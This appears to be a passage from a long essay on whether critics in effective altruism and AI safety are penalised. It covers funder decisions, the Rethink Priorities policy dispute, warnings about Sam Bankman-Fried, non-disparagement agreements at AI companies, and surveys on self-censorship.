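The promises that funders made in that thread cost them nothing at the time. Their later decisions are better evidence.

Open Philanthropy supported the Global Priorities Institute while David Thorstad, a philosopher and research fellow there, wrote papers arguing that longtermists overstate the value of reducing existential risk. So an institution did not automatically lose its grants for employing a critic. But Thorstad's job at a university centre gave him protection that an independent researcher applying directly to a funder wouldn't have had.

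The next example is harder to interpret. In June 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave several areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. Forum users said these included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, objected that this was closer to a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions than to a withdrawal from certain areas. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority, yet it apparently could no longer get a grant. He added that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from setting up ways to bring in other donors.

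Moskovitz said he made the change because he had limited time and energy to defend grants, remained unconvinced by some of the work, and felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He didn't want to find out he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his team told him the public would still hold him responsible. People in San Francisco already blamed him for supporting a district attorney he hadn't voted for, because he had once funded a group that later backed the man.

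Moskovitz also accepted Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's own staff felt, conceding that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Funders seldom admit this much about people whose work they pay for, though Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's impression and had no survey of the staff.

Little of the work that lost funding was criticism of Good Ventures or of EA's leaders, so this was not a clear case of suppression, and a donor doesn't owe money to every project. In the thread about Cremer and Kemp's paper, one commenter argued that funders should never make agreement a condition of support, and another replied that an animal rights funder can surely prefer applicants who care about animals. Both have a point, because a funder has to choose its goals but will learn less from researchers if it also chooses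 the conclusions they may reach while pursuing those goals. Habryka thought Moskovitz had restricted conclusions in this way, while Moskovitz thought he was declining to take responsibility for a community he no longer trusted.

The argument led Moskovitz to say that he would explain fewer decisions, because each explanation gave people more to attack. That may spare him some trouble, but applicants who don't know why others lost their grants will have to guess, and some will guess that it was for saying the wrong thing.

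Harsh criticism didn't end Habryka's relationship with Moskovitz. Habryka had told Moskovitz in public that his giving was, on the whole, "quite bad for the world". Two years later Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz was on the initial list of donors with about $5 million. Moskovitz has also joined SFF, one of the schemes that Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged. But Habryka runs a website that much of the field reads, so he was better placed to survive a quarrel than a junior researcher would be.

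SFF provides the most direct link between speech and a lost grant. In October 2026, according to Manifund, it withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It had already paid him an earlier grant. It's unclear from this wording what the statements were, or whether SFF penalised an opinion or enforced a standard of conduct. SFF's organisers also say they don't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. A funder could use a rule like that to exclude abuse, but also to exclude a critic who was harsh and correct.

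Many penalties for criticism, if they occur, would be much harder to see. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. A critic they pass over never receives a refusal, so neither she nor the funder can show whether her views counted against her.

SFF and Lightcone Commons take applications, but they draw their evaluators largely from the community. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators, so someone who thinks he is badly wrong about AI may have to ask him for money. SFF has created a panel of nine outside organisations, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, to comment on disputed grants. The panel has no vote, but someone who has criticised one of its members might still hesitate to apply.

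### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz but ties it more closely to the companies it studies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's co-founders runs the team that makes its AI safety grants. Moore thinks newly wealthy donors could bring the largest expansion in funding effective giving has seen. Some have belonged to the movement for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged as a student to give away 10 percent of his income. Moore cautions that nobody knows whether or when the money will arrive, or how much of it the donors will give according to EA principles.

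Anthropic's staff would be many separate donors, so a critic of Coefficient who had lost one grant might get another from one of them. But their wealth depends on Anthropic's shares, so for a critic of Anthropic they would be closer to the five funders who all believe in what Mara attacked. A research group that hopes for their money has a motive to criticize the company less, though this doesn't show that any group has done so.

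Some funders limit their financial ties to AI companies to reduce conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would, by default, keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. These rules cover only what the two funders accept or own, so they don't reduce the conflict for a small research group whose other donors work at Anthropic.

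## Speaking against one's own organisation or its leaders

A junior researcher seldom deals with funders directly. Her employer does, and it also has a say in what she publishes, whom she writes to and whether she keeps her job.

### How an employer can limit criticism

Review before publication is the most visible way an employer controls what staff say. If Mara's charity requires a director to approve whatever staff write, the director can correct her article about the double-counted estimate, delay it or refuse to put the charity's name on it. An employer can also require staff to consult a manager before they answer a funder's questions. It can rebuke an employee informally, which leaves no written record but still teaches her colleagues what to avoid. And it can restrict speech by contract. A confidentiality clause forbids an employee to reveal certain information, while a non-disparagement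 clause forbids her to say things that make the employer look bad, even if they are true.

A charity has good reason to keep its donors' names and unfinished negotiations private, whether or not they reflect well on it. But an employee who tells a funder that a published estimate is wrong reveals no secret, and a rule against doing so restricts her honest opinion. One way to recognise such a rule is to check whether it also applies to praise. If she needs permission to call the estimate wrong but not to call it excellent, funders will hear too much praise.

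An employer doesn't have to put its name to views it rejects. If the charity refuses to publish Mara's article as its own position, that does her little harm if she can post it under her own name the same day.

ConcernedEAs wrote in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* that they had heard of people facing "(soft) censorship from their superiors" for deep critiques of prominent members' ideas. They gave few details, so the claim is hard to assess. In another case, a former employee has described what happened at some length, and his employer has responded publicly.

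### The Rethink Priorities case

In the EA Forum thread *Can you assure me that Rethink's researchers are independent?*, Rethink Priorities answered that it could. It said that none of its contracts let a client veto its findings, and that it had often turned away clients who only wanted their beliefs confirmed. It also said that staff who disagreed with management about what to publish had always been free to publish in a personal capacity. One client supplied about 47 percent of its income in 2023, but the organisation said it could survive losing that client.

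Saulius Šimčikas, who had worked at Rethink Priorities for four years, then described an exception. Open Philanthropy had asked several people for their opinions on a wild animal welfare grant. He listed the pros and cons and recommended the grant, but added that he didn't think effective altruists should fund many researchers in the area because he didn't find it very promising. He said that when Rethink Priorities later asked him to resign, it gave that sentence as one of the reasons. Management told him the sentence was not okay because Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of Rethink Priorities' wild animal work.

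Šimčikas soon clarified that he had already told the organisation he would leave in three months, and that a colleague who was supposed to work closely with him during that time no longer wanted to. He thought this was the main reason the organisation asked him to leave at once, and said that it made sense.

Marcus Davis, one of the organisation's two chief executives, replied that he was "very sorry that you felt that way". He wrote that "neither this incident, nor our disagreement over WAW [wild animal welfare] views" had caused the resignation, and that "we made no attempt to censor your views". The two men therefore disagree about whether the email contributed to the resignation. Davis didn't confirm or deny that anyone had rebuked Šimčikas over the email, and one reader complained about this.

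Davis also explained that the organisation's policy was for management to know in advance, and to know the gist, if a researcher planned to send a funder something implying that the funder should seriously cut its support for a department. He sometimes wanted the organisation to "speak with a unified voice to our most important donors", so that nobody mistook one researcher's view for everyone's. He added that staff did not have to agree with the organisation's leaders or donors.

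Šimčikas objected that nobody would have minded if he had told Open Philanthropy he was excited about wild animal research. His email had taken him half an hour, and Open Philanthropy told him it had helped. Under the policy, he would have had to ask a new manager to go to the directors about a message that threatened their funding. He thought he might have ignored Open Philanthropy's email instead. He considered himself unusually disagreeable, so he expected other employees to be even less willing to ask.

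The effect can be large even if no manager objects. Suppose a funder consults 20 researchers, and 10 favour more money for an area while 10 oppose it. All the supporters reply, but four of the opponents don't, because they decide a conversation with the directors isn't worth the trouble. The funder receives 10 replies in favour and six against, so evenly split opinion looks 62.5 percent favourable.

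A funder who knew about the policy could allow for this. One reader, a practising lawyer, asked Rethink Priorities to publish the policy and warned that donors would otherwise have to assume that management had influenced everything its researchers told them. Donors want those researchers to be more like academics than like lawyers, whose statements at work aren't expected to go against the client's interests. The lawyer proposed letting staff decline to sign an answer they disagreed with and ordinarily attach their own views, which managers would see in advance but couldn't alter.

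Oliver Habryka, who sometimes acts as a funder, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". He had assumed he could ask researchers for their opinions without their employers knowing. He thought even a duty to tell management afterwards would discourage people, and he encouraged funders to question his own staff at Lightcone in confidence. Rethink Priorities answered that it had about 70 people and Lightcone about 7, so it needed rules that would make no sense for Lightcone. Habryka thought such a policy did more harm in a larger organisation, while another commenter pointed out that large law firms and consultancies guard their information more strictly than small businesses do.

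As Davis described it, the policy requires notice rather than permission. A director whose department may lose funding has some claim to advance notice, and the danger was real, since Good Ventures stopped funding work on wild animals in 2024. Still, a researcher can prevent most confusion by writing that she speaks only for herself, as one commenter suggested. If she does, the notice mainly gives management time to protect its funding.

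Rethink Priorities also declined to publish several articles in which Šimčikas explained why he no longer prioritised wild animals. One reader suspected that funding was the reason, because the summary article later received more upvotes than almost any of the organisation's own posts. Šimčikas didn't support this suspicion. He recalled that Davis saw the articles as opinion pieces and wanted the organisation to publish work closer to academic standards. The rejected articles included some that posed no threat to its funding. Davis also told Šimčikas he could finish all the articles in paid time, which an employer trying to suppress his argument would be unlikely to do. Šimčikas took unpaid leave instead.

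Šimčikas thought the email might have been the only such incident in his four years there. He suggested asking employees anonymously whether his case was isolated, and Vasco Grilo, another Forum user, later ran a poll on pressure from employers.

### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Accusing a powerful person of misconduct carries further risks, because he can retaliate and his friends may take his side. Sam Bankman-Fried had many friends in EA. Before he was rich, he was one of the largest donors to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *We need an independent investigation*, an EA Forum post that reviews the public record. He had also sat on the Centre's board and worked there for about two months.

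In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre, launched Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that planned to give half its profits to EA causes. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes what followed, using documents from the time and interviews with seven people. In April 2018 four executives confronted Bankman-Fried. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and said that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to step down, and the other four members of the management team resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

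In the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it, Mac Aulay and others warned three prominent effective altruists about Bankman-Fried: William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Four people told TIME that in these conversations Mac Aulay had questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty, brought up his relationships with subordinates, and described how he had taken full ownership of the firm despite promising otherwise.

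TIME's sources said the leaders played the warnings down as ordinary start-up quarrels or as one person's word against another's. In an email among senior members, one wrote that MacAskill had dismissed their concerns as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call with her in late 2018. Bouscal was waiting with Mac Aulay at the time and spoke to her straight afterwards, but her account is second-hand and the two are close friends. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while a law firm was investigating, and Karnofsky did not respond.

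The warnings got some attention. One person told TIME that the Centre had held an internal inquiry in 2019, the year Bankman-Fried left its board. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, also citing one person, reports that the trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. The two reports may describe the same episode.

MacAskill's recollections differ from TIME's account, and the public record doesn't show which is right. In public interviews, including Greenberg's (2024) *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, he recalled complaints that Bankman-Fried was a bad manager who took too many risks. He said he heard about the dispute only afterwards, and knew of one relationship between Bankman-Fried and a colleague, which nobody had described to him as a problem. TIME's sources say the warnings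 were about ethics and began before the confrontation.

Several people spoke up, but others didn't. One early employee who kept quiet told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA discouraged criticism, especially from people who hoped to work at EA organisations. Someone who did warn others remembered him boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky "would believe me over you". If he said this, he was using the community's trust in its leaders as a threat, perhaps without their knowledge.

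The leaders may also have discounted the warnings because of who gave them. A senior member told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay after internal politics at the Centre. An accuser's reliability matters when an accusation about private conduct depends on testimony, whereas distrust would be a bad reason to ignore Mara, whose arithmetic anyone can check. Distrust of Mac Aulay was still a weak reason to discount the warnings, because the rest of the management team had resigned too.

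Another warning came in July 2022, four months before FTX failed. Someone told a private online group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, according to a New Yorker report that *We need an independent investigation* quotes. The sender called his reputation "a major PR vulnerability" for EA. A member of the group remembered "surprisingly little engagement" with the message. MacAskill said he didn't recall seeing it.

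By 2022, the movement had a great deal of money to lose. Bankman-Fried's fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months that year, including over $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill. One of TIME's sources blamed greed. But the leaders received most of the warnings in 2018 and 2019, before FTX had made Bankman-Fried a multibillionaire. Money therefore seems a better explanation for the silence in 2022 than for the earlier dismissals, which may have had more to do with friendship.

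### The contest entry on conflicts of interest

On 31 August 2022 a pseudonymous writer entered an essay, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, in a competition for criticism of EA. The prize money came from the regranting programme of Bankman-Fried's fund, according to *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*.

The essay argued that "the EA community has an incentive to protect SBF's reputation", because any scandal about him would damage the movement he funded. Members might therefore ignore or play down criticism of him, or censor themselves without realising it. Its main example was 80,000 Hours, which had published flattering coverage of Bankman-Fried and presented his donations as a reason to admire him, but not as a conflict of interest.

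The essay won no prize, though one member of the judging panel recommended it for raising an important risk while disagreeing with some of its claims. ConcernedEAs cited its treatment as an example of how EA receives deep critiques, and wrote that the author had feared for their career. The author's own disclaimer is milder. They wrote that they had no affiliation with EA, and that without the pseudonym, fear of reputational damage might have led them to censor themselves. They had also felt tempted to soften the essay for a jury of effective altruists.

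The essay correctly predicted the damage that a scandal would do, but it contained no evidence that one was coming. Its author called it "almost secondary" whether the incentives had affected anyone's behaviour, and cared more that the movement seemed unable to recognise or reduce its conflicts of interest. A judge could reasonably have wanted evidence that behaviour had been affected. ConcernedEAs also mention a comment that gave more specific reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried. They say readers voted it down heavily and the commenter deleted it, although other users later doubted that many people had voted against it.

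### What the inquiries examined

Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, reported that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. At Bankman-Fried's trial, three of his associates testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

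The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) examined how the British branch had protected its money and managed its relationships with funders. One of the branch's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's fund. The regulator found that people couldn't always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise a conflict of interest, and before October 2022 new trustees didn't have to declare one. The contest entry was therefore right about the charity's weak safeguards, but the regulator found no evidence that any conflict over FTX's money had gone unmanaged, and it praised the trustees for acting quickly after the collapse.

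Neither investigation published an account of who had received the warnings about Bankman-Fried's character or how they had responded. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in 2023, said that some EA leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted him, and then shown no interest in reform. She called for an external inquiry with public findings. *We need an independent investigation* supports her, though its author doubts that any leader knew about the fraud or should have anticipated it. One commenter had the impression that few other board members shared Kagan's criticisms. The author replied that board members had reasons not to voice such concerns, and that an inquiry could find out whether others shared them without naming anyone.

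Leaders stayed silent partly for legal reasons. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that he had felt ready to speak months after the collapse, but his advisers kept postponing the date when he could safely do so. Effective Ventures was also extremely cautious about communication. It later conceded in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that it had made mistakes that hurt the community.

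### Warnings that prove wrong

Hindsight makes it easy to be unfair to the people who received the warnings. Nobody who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 claims to have foreseen the fraud. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by an early Alameda employee, points out that staff who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda.

The case is also famous because the accusers were right. Suppose a movement has 100 prominent donors and managers, five of whom are dishonest. Former colleagues accuse four of the five, and also 19 of the 95 honest people, perhaps after an ordinary falling-out. Only 4 of the 23 accusations, or about 17 percent, are correct. If scandals later expose the four, journalists will discover that leaders ignored four accurate warnings, and few people will hear of the other 19. Nobody has collected the warnings that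 EA's leaders received about other people, so the real proportion of accurate warnings is unknown.

A 17 percent chance is far too low to condemn anyone but high enough to justify some checking. A commenter on *We need an independent investigation* doubted that any EA group outside FTX would say it had been responsible for spending even $60,000 on investigating the company. Spending that much on each of the 23 accusations would cost about $1.4 million, less than 1 percent of what Bankman-Fried's fund gave away in 2022. An investigation might still have failed. The same commenter thought that investigating someone so powerful would have been very hard and would have required financial independence that few EA organisations have.

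The leaders could also easily have stopped vouching for Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for him, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" He could have given a more guarded reply without believing every accusation from 2018.

### Agreements and whistleblowers at AI companies

People who speak against an AI company can lose much larger sums. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

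This went well beyond confidentiality, since it covered criticism based entirely on public information. The secrecy made it worse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they were obliged to be. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, dropped the clause, and released former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual.

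Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had stopped using them because they conflicted with its mission. He said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns.

Some employees now have legal protection as well. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These laws would help an engineer who found that her company had hidden a dangerous test result, but would do little for a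 colleague who only disagrees with the company's safety strategy and wants to say so in public.

Public letters can show how risky staff consider such criticism, depending on what the letters call for. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it withheld their names. Staff also signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that letter, so employees of those companies who signed it were agreeing with their employers.

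## What members say in surveys and anonymous polls

A survey could show how many members keep their objections to themselves, which individual cases can't, because it can reach people who have never posted a criticism. Effective altruists often survey one another, but nobody appears to have published a broad survey of them or of AI safety researchers that asks directly how often they withhold an opinion and why. The existing figures cover related matters, such as how happy members are and what they think everyone else believes.

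### How satisfied members are

Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, the main regular survey of the movement. In 2024, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community 7.11 out of 10 on average, slightly below 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The margin of error implies that very roughly 1,800 people answered the question.

People who gave AI risk high priority were more satisfied than those who gave it low priority. For global poverty, satisfaction peaked among those who gave it middling priority and was lower among its strongest supporters. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, engagement was by far the strongest predictor of which causes respondents favoured. Highly engaged people rated AI risk, animal welfare and building the EA movement more highly, while less engaged people put more weight on climate change, global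 health and poverty.

Perhaps members who share the leaders' priorities feel at home and the rest become less involved. Rethink Priorities also suggested that some people give low ratings to everything. That may partly explain the link between satisfaction and prioritizing AI risk, but it can't explain why the strongest supporters of work on poverty were less satisfied than the lukewarm ones.

Average satisfaction is a poor measure of whether dissent is suppressed. Suppose 90 members say whatever they think and rate the community 7.5, while ten are afraid to speak and rate it 4. The average is 7.15, close to the survey's actual average. If the ten leave, the average rises to 7.5 and the community looks healthier.

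About 86 percent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but as Rethink Priorities pointed out, the survey couldn't reach people who had already left. Satisfaction averaged 7.55 among people who joined in 2024 and 6.25 among those who joined before 2010. Departures alone don't explain this gap, because if unhappy members simply left, the early joiners who remain ought to be happier. They may have grown less happy over time, or they may always have been harder to please.

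### Why some are dissatisfied

Rethink Priorities ran a smaller survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. It invited people who had taken an earlier EA Survey and agreed to follow-ups, and advertised on the EA Forum. The 398 respondents rated their satisfaction at 6.77 on average. In answer to an open-ended question, 304 of them gave reasons for any dissatisfaction, which Rethink Priorities staff sorted into categories.

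One category, "epistemics", included groupthink, overconfidence, unwarranted deference and a failure to consider alternative views. It ranked below five others as a "very important" reason:

- how the community chooses between causes (22 percent)
- leadership (20 percent)
- diversity and justice (19 percent)
- scandals (18 percent)
- too much focus on AI, existential risk and longtermism (16 percent)

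At most 16 percent of those who gave reasons, or about 49 people, named epistemics as very important. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to do so, which is mildly worrying because they know the community best.

Even an exact percentage for epistemics wouldn't measure how many people feel silenced. Respondents in that category may think effective altruists are overconfident and say so openly. Someone afraid to criticise a funder may have listed the concentration of money, which was counted separately. And because respondents had to think of reasons themselves, a person could have felt pressure to conform but written only about FTX.

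The survey may also have missed the most dissatisfied people. One reader inferred that they had stopped answering, because satisfaction had fallen since late 2022, with fewer scores of 9 or 10 and more between 3 and 5, yet almost nobody gave a 1. Rethink Priorities replied that too few people had ever chosen the lowest scores to support that inference. In its earlier *FTX community response survey results*, it had said that the opposite bias was also possible, since people hurt by the FTX collapse might be more eager to respond.

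About 31 percent of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15 percent had stopped promoting EA for a while. They were mostly hiding a tarnished name from outsiders, and people who hold back in this way can still argue fiercely with other effective altruists.

### Questions about deference

A few surveys have asked about deference, which can keep people from forming objections. At one event, organisers asked attendees how much their organisations ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. An organisation may defer because it trusts the funder's judgement or because it wants the funder's money, and the question doesn't separate the two.

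Members are much less willing to defer to outsiders. In a 2024 Rethink Priorities survey, 21 percent agreed that the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics rather than embrace contrarian views, and 50 percent disagreed. This fits Cremer's complaint that effective altruists trust their own leaders more than academics, although people who reject deference to experts don't necessarily defer to leaders.

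Polls of invited insiders can make agreement look broader than it is. After one poll of people at a meeting on AI risk, a commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by people central to that cluster, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

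### The 2019 list of unpopular opinions

In September 2019 a Forum user invited people to anonymously submit opinions they would be reluctant to express in front of their peers. The idea came from an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who suggested that anyone with no such opinions probably just believes what they are told. The form received more than a hundred entries. Some proposed reducing abortions as an EA cause, while others doubted that chickens mattered much, criticised polyamory, or argued that the Centre for Effective Altruism had done more harm than good.

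Counting these entries would be a mistake because anyone could submit as many as they liked, and some were worded so similarly that one reader suspected a single author. The abortion cause was proposed three times, possibly by the same person. Users of forums hostile to EA had also shared the link, and an outsider seems to have written the entry that called EA a waste of money and time.

Some of the opinions weren't obviously taboo. One commenter had applied to a Centre for Effective Altruism fellowship in 2017 with a research proposal on abortion and was invited to join. A Forum moderator who worked for the Centre thought many of the opinions would reflect well on people who argued for them properly, and offered to help edit their posts. So people may have feared a penalty that nobody would have imposed, though the moderator could speak only for herself.

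Readers disagreed about how to recognise a taboo. A commenter who worked at a charity argued that effective altruists lose standing for bad arguments, not for strange conclusions. He had publicly criticised an EA organisation and, as far as he knew, had suffered no harm. Another replied that the test is what share of the people who hold an opinion voice it. If 400 people hold an opinion and 20 defend it openly, people may be suppressing it heavily even though it comes up all the time. The form shows neither number, so it can't settle the disagreement.

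A third commenter thought that people lose standing for bad arguments only when they challenge something mainstream in EA. Members accept "I'm a utilitarian" without question, the commenter wrote, but anyone who says "I'm not a utilitarian" has to defend it to a room full of philosophy graduates. A newcomer can decide that staying quiet is easier even if nobody in the room intends to penalize dissent.

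The commenter from the charity also thought the form should never have existed. Someone had shared it at his workplace, and he thought it could badly damage EA's reputation there. Other commenters defended the form, and one said he would be deeply saddened if the community punished people for organising such polls.

### Grilo's poll on pressure from employers

Vasco Grilo started his poll in January 2024, after reading Saulius Šimčikas's account of his dispute with Rethink Priorities. He asked how much pressure people felt against externally expressing views that differed from those of their manager or organisation. Twelve people answered:

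| Pressure | Answers | Employers or jobs that respondents gave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80,000 Hours; one gave none |
| Mild | 2 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED); Charity Entrepreneurship |
| Moderate | 2 | a software company; a public service job |
| Significant | 1 | none |
| Extreme | 5 | the British civil service; a lawyer outside EA; a large retailer; two gave none |

Ten of the twelve participants felt at least some pressure, but nobody who reported more than mild pressure named an EA employer. The civil servant in the group was describing a duty of political neutrality that came with the job. One participant said in the comments that they had misread the question, which was about speaking to outsiders, not colleagues.

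The form had optional fields for the respondent's name, employer and manager, and the answers were published. This may have deterred the people Grilo most wanted to hear from. Four respondents left their employer blank, so we don't know how many of them work for EA organisations.

In his own answer, Grilo described his work as a contractor for ALLFED, which prepares for disasters that would cut off food supplies. He had publicly shared sceptical arguments about nuclear winter, and sensed that ALLFED and his manager would have preferred him not to. He felt mild pressure, but still enjoyed the work and had no trouble renewing his contract. He guessed that most Forum users with his opinions wouldn't have posted them.

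Anonymity doesn't always remove the discomfort. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers, even though they thought it was anonymous. They worried that high numbers would make them or the community look weird, but gave them anyway. MacAskill had described the opposite pressure, to hold high estimates of the risk from AI. Someone who cares what both insiders and outsiders think may feel both pressures.

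### What members think other members believe

AE Studio, a company that does AI alignment research, came closest to measuring pluralistic ignorance. In spring 2024 it surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. It promised to donate $40 for each eligible participant. To be eligible, effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and alignment researchers had to have current grant funding.

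AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes several gaps between respondents' ratings of how much they agreed with a statement and their later ratings of how much they thought their community as a whole believed it.

| Group | Statement | Own views | Beliefs about the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | AI and other existential risks are a promising cause | average 3.84 out of 5 | average 4.43 out of 5 |
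| Effective altruists | Longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus | about 25% agreed, 45% disagreed | more than 40% expected agreement |
| Alignment researchers | AGI will arrive within five years | leaned towards no | leaned towards yes |
| Alignment researchers | Advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are incompatible | leaned towards no | leaned towards yes |

Members of both groups also greatly overestimated how much their peers valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much their peers valued hard work and getting on with people. Alignment researchers were more hopeful about their field's progress than they expected one another to be. But Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that alignment researchers accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found most promising.

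People who doubted that longtermism should dominate EA seem to have underestimated how many others shared their doubt. AE Studio compared these errors to the false consensus effect, but that term usually means overestimating how many people share one's own opinion, so pluralistic ignorance is a closer match.

Part of the gap could come from the way AE Studio asked the question. Suppose 60 of 100 members somewhat agree with a statement, which scores 4 points, and 40 somewhat disagree, which scores 2, for an average of 3.2. All 100 know this, so when asked what the community believes, they all answer "somewhat agree". The average prediction is then 4, and the members appear to be wrong by 0.8 points although nobody has made a mistake. That is more than the gap on AI and existential risk, which was about 0.6 points. AE Studio suggested that a future survey could avoid this problem by letting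 people predict the full spread of answers. The results on AGI and on longtermism as a primary focus are harder to explain this way, because the predictions and the respondents' own views leaned in opposite directions.

A more serious objection, from a researcher at Rethink Priorities, was that AE Studio had checked predictions about the whole community against the answers of 250 people who chose to take part. If those people were unrepresentative, the predictions might have been right. In Rethink Priorities' larger surveys, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk among all respondents, and animal welfare ranked well behind both. Among more than 500 people working at EA organisations, AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest.

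AE Studio replied that its respondents were more involved in EA than the average person in those surveys. This is a weak defense, since Rethink Priorities found that the most involved people supported longtermist causes most strongly. AE Studio acknowledged that Rethink Priorities' 2020 results were closer to its respondents' predictions than to their own views.

Rethink Priorities asked how much priority each cause should get, while AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and people can call every cause promising. The Rethink Priorities researcher suspected that "promising" might also suggest a young cause with room to grow. Someone who favours longtermist causes might still not want EA to have a primary focus. Both sides accepted that at least a significant minority thought EA had moved too far towards AI and longtermism.

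These objections do not undermine the results for alignment researchers, though that sample was small and also self-selected. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* describes similar confusion among people the organisers spoke to, who had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. That could easily happen in a fast-growing field even if nobody were hiding an opinion.

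Some of AE Studio's respondents complained in free-text answers that the alignment field was small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. AE Studio used a language model to summarise those answers and didn't say how many people made this complaint. It also didn't ask whether people had kept quiet because of what they thought others believed.

### Surveys of academics

Researchers have asked academics about self-censorship much more directly. In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, surveyed 6,269 academics at 55 colleges and universities. Thirty-five percent said they had recently toned down something they had written for fear of controversy, compared with 9 percent in a survey of social scientists during the McCarthy era.

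Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 American psychology professors in 2021, after interviewing 41 to find out which conclusions their field treated as taboo. Almost all worried about social sanctions if they said what they believed about these conclusions. Those who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true reported more self-censorship, so anyone judging by public statements would underestimate support for the taboo conclusions. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear as untenured ones. If effective altruists are similar, secure funding might do less than one would hope to help critics speak openly, because they could still lose friends.

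These figures don't show whether effective altruists censor themselves more than academics do, because small changes in a question can greatly change the results. In FIRE's survey, 35 percent had toned down their writing, while 27 percent felt unable to speak freely for fear of how students, administrators or colleagues would respond. The professors in Clark's study were considering topics chosen because they were taboo, and would probably have reported less fear about grant sizes or AI forecasts.

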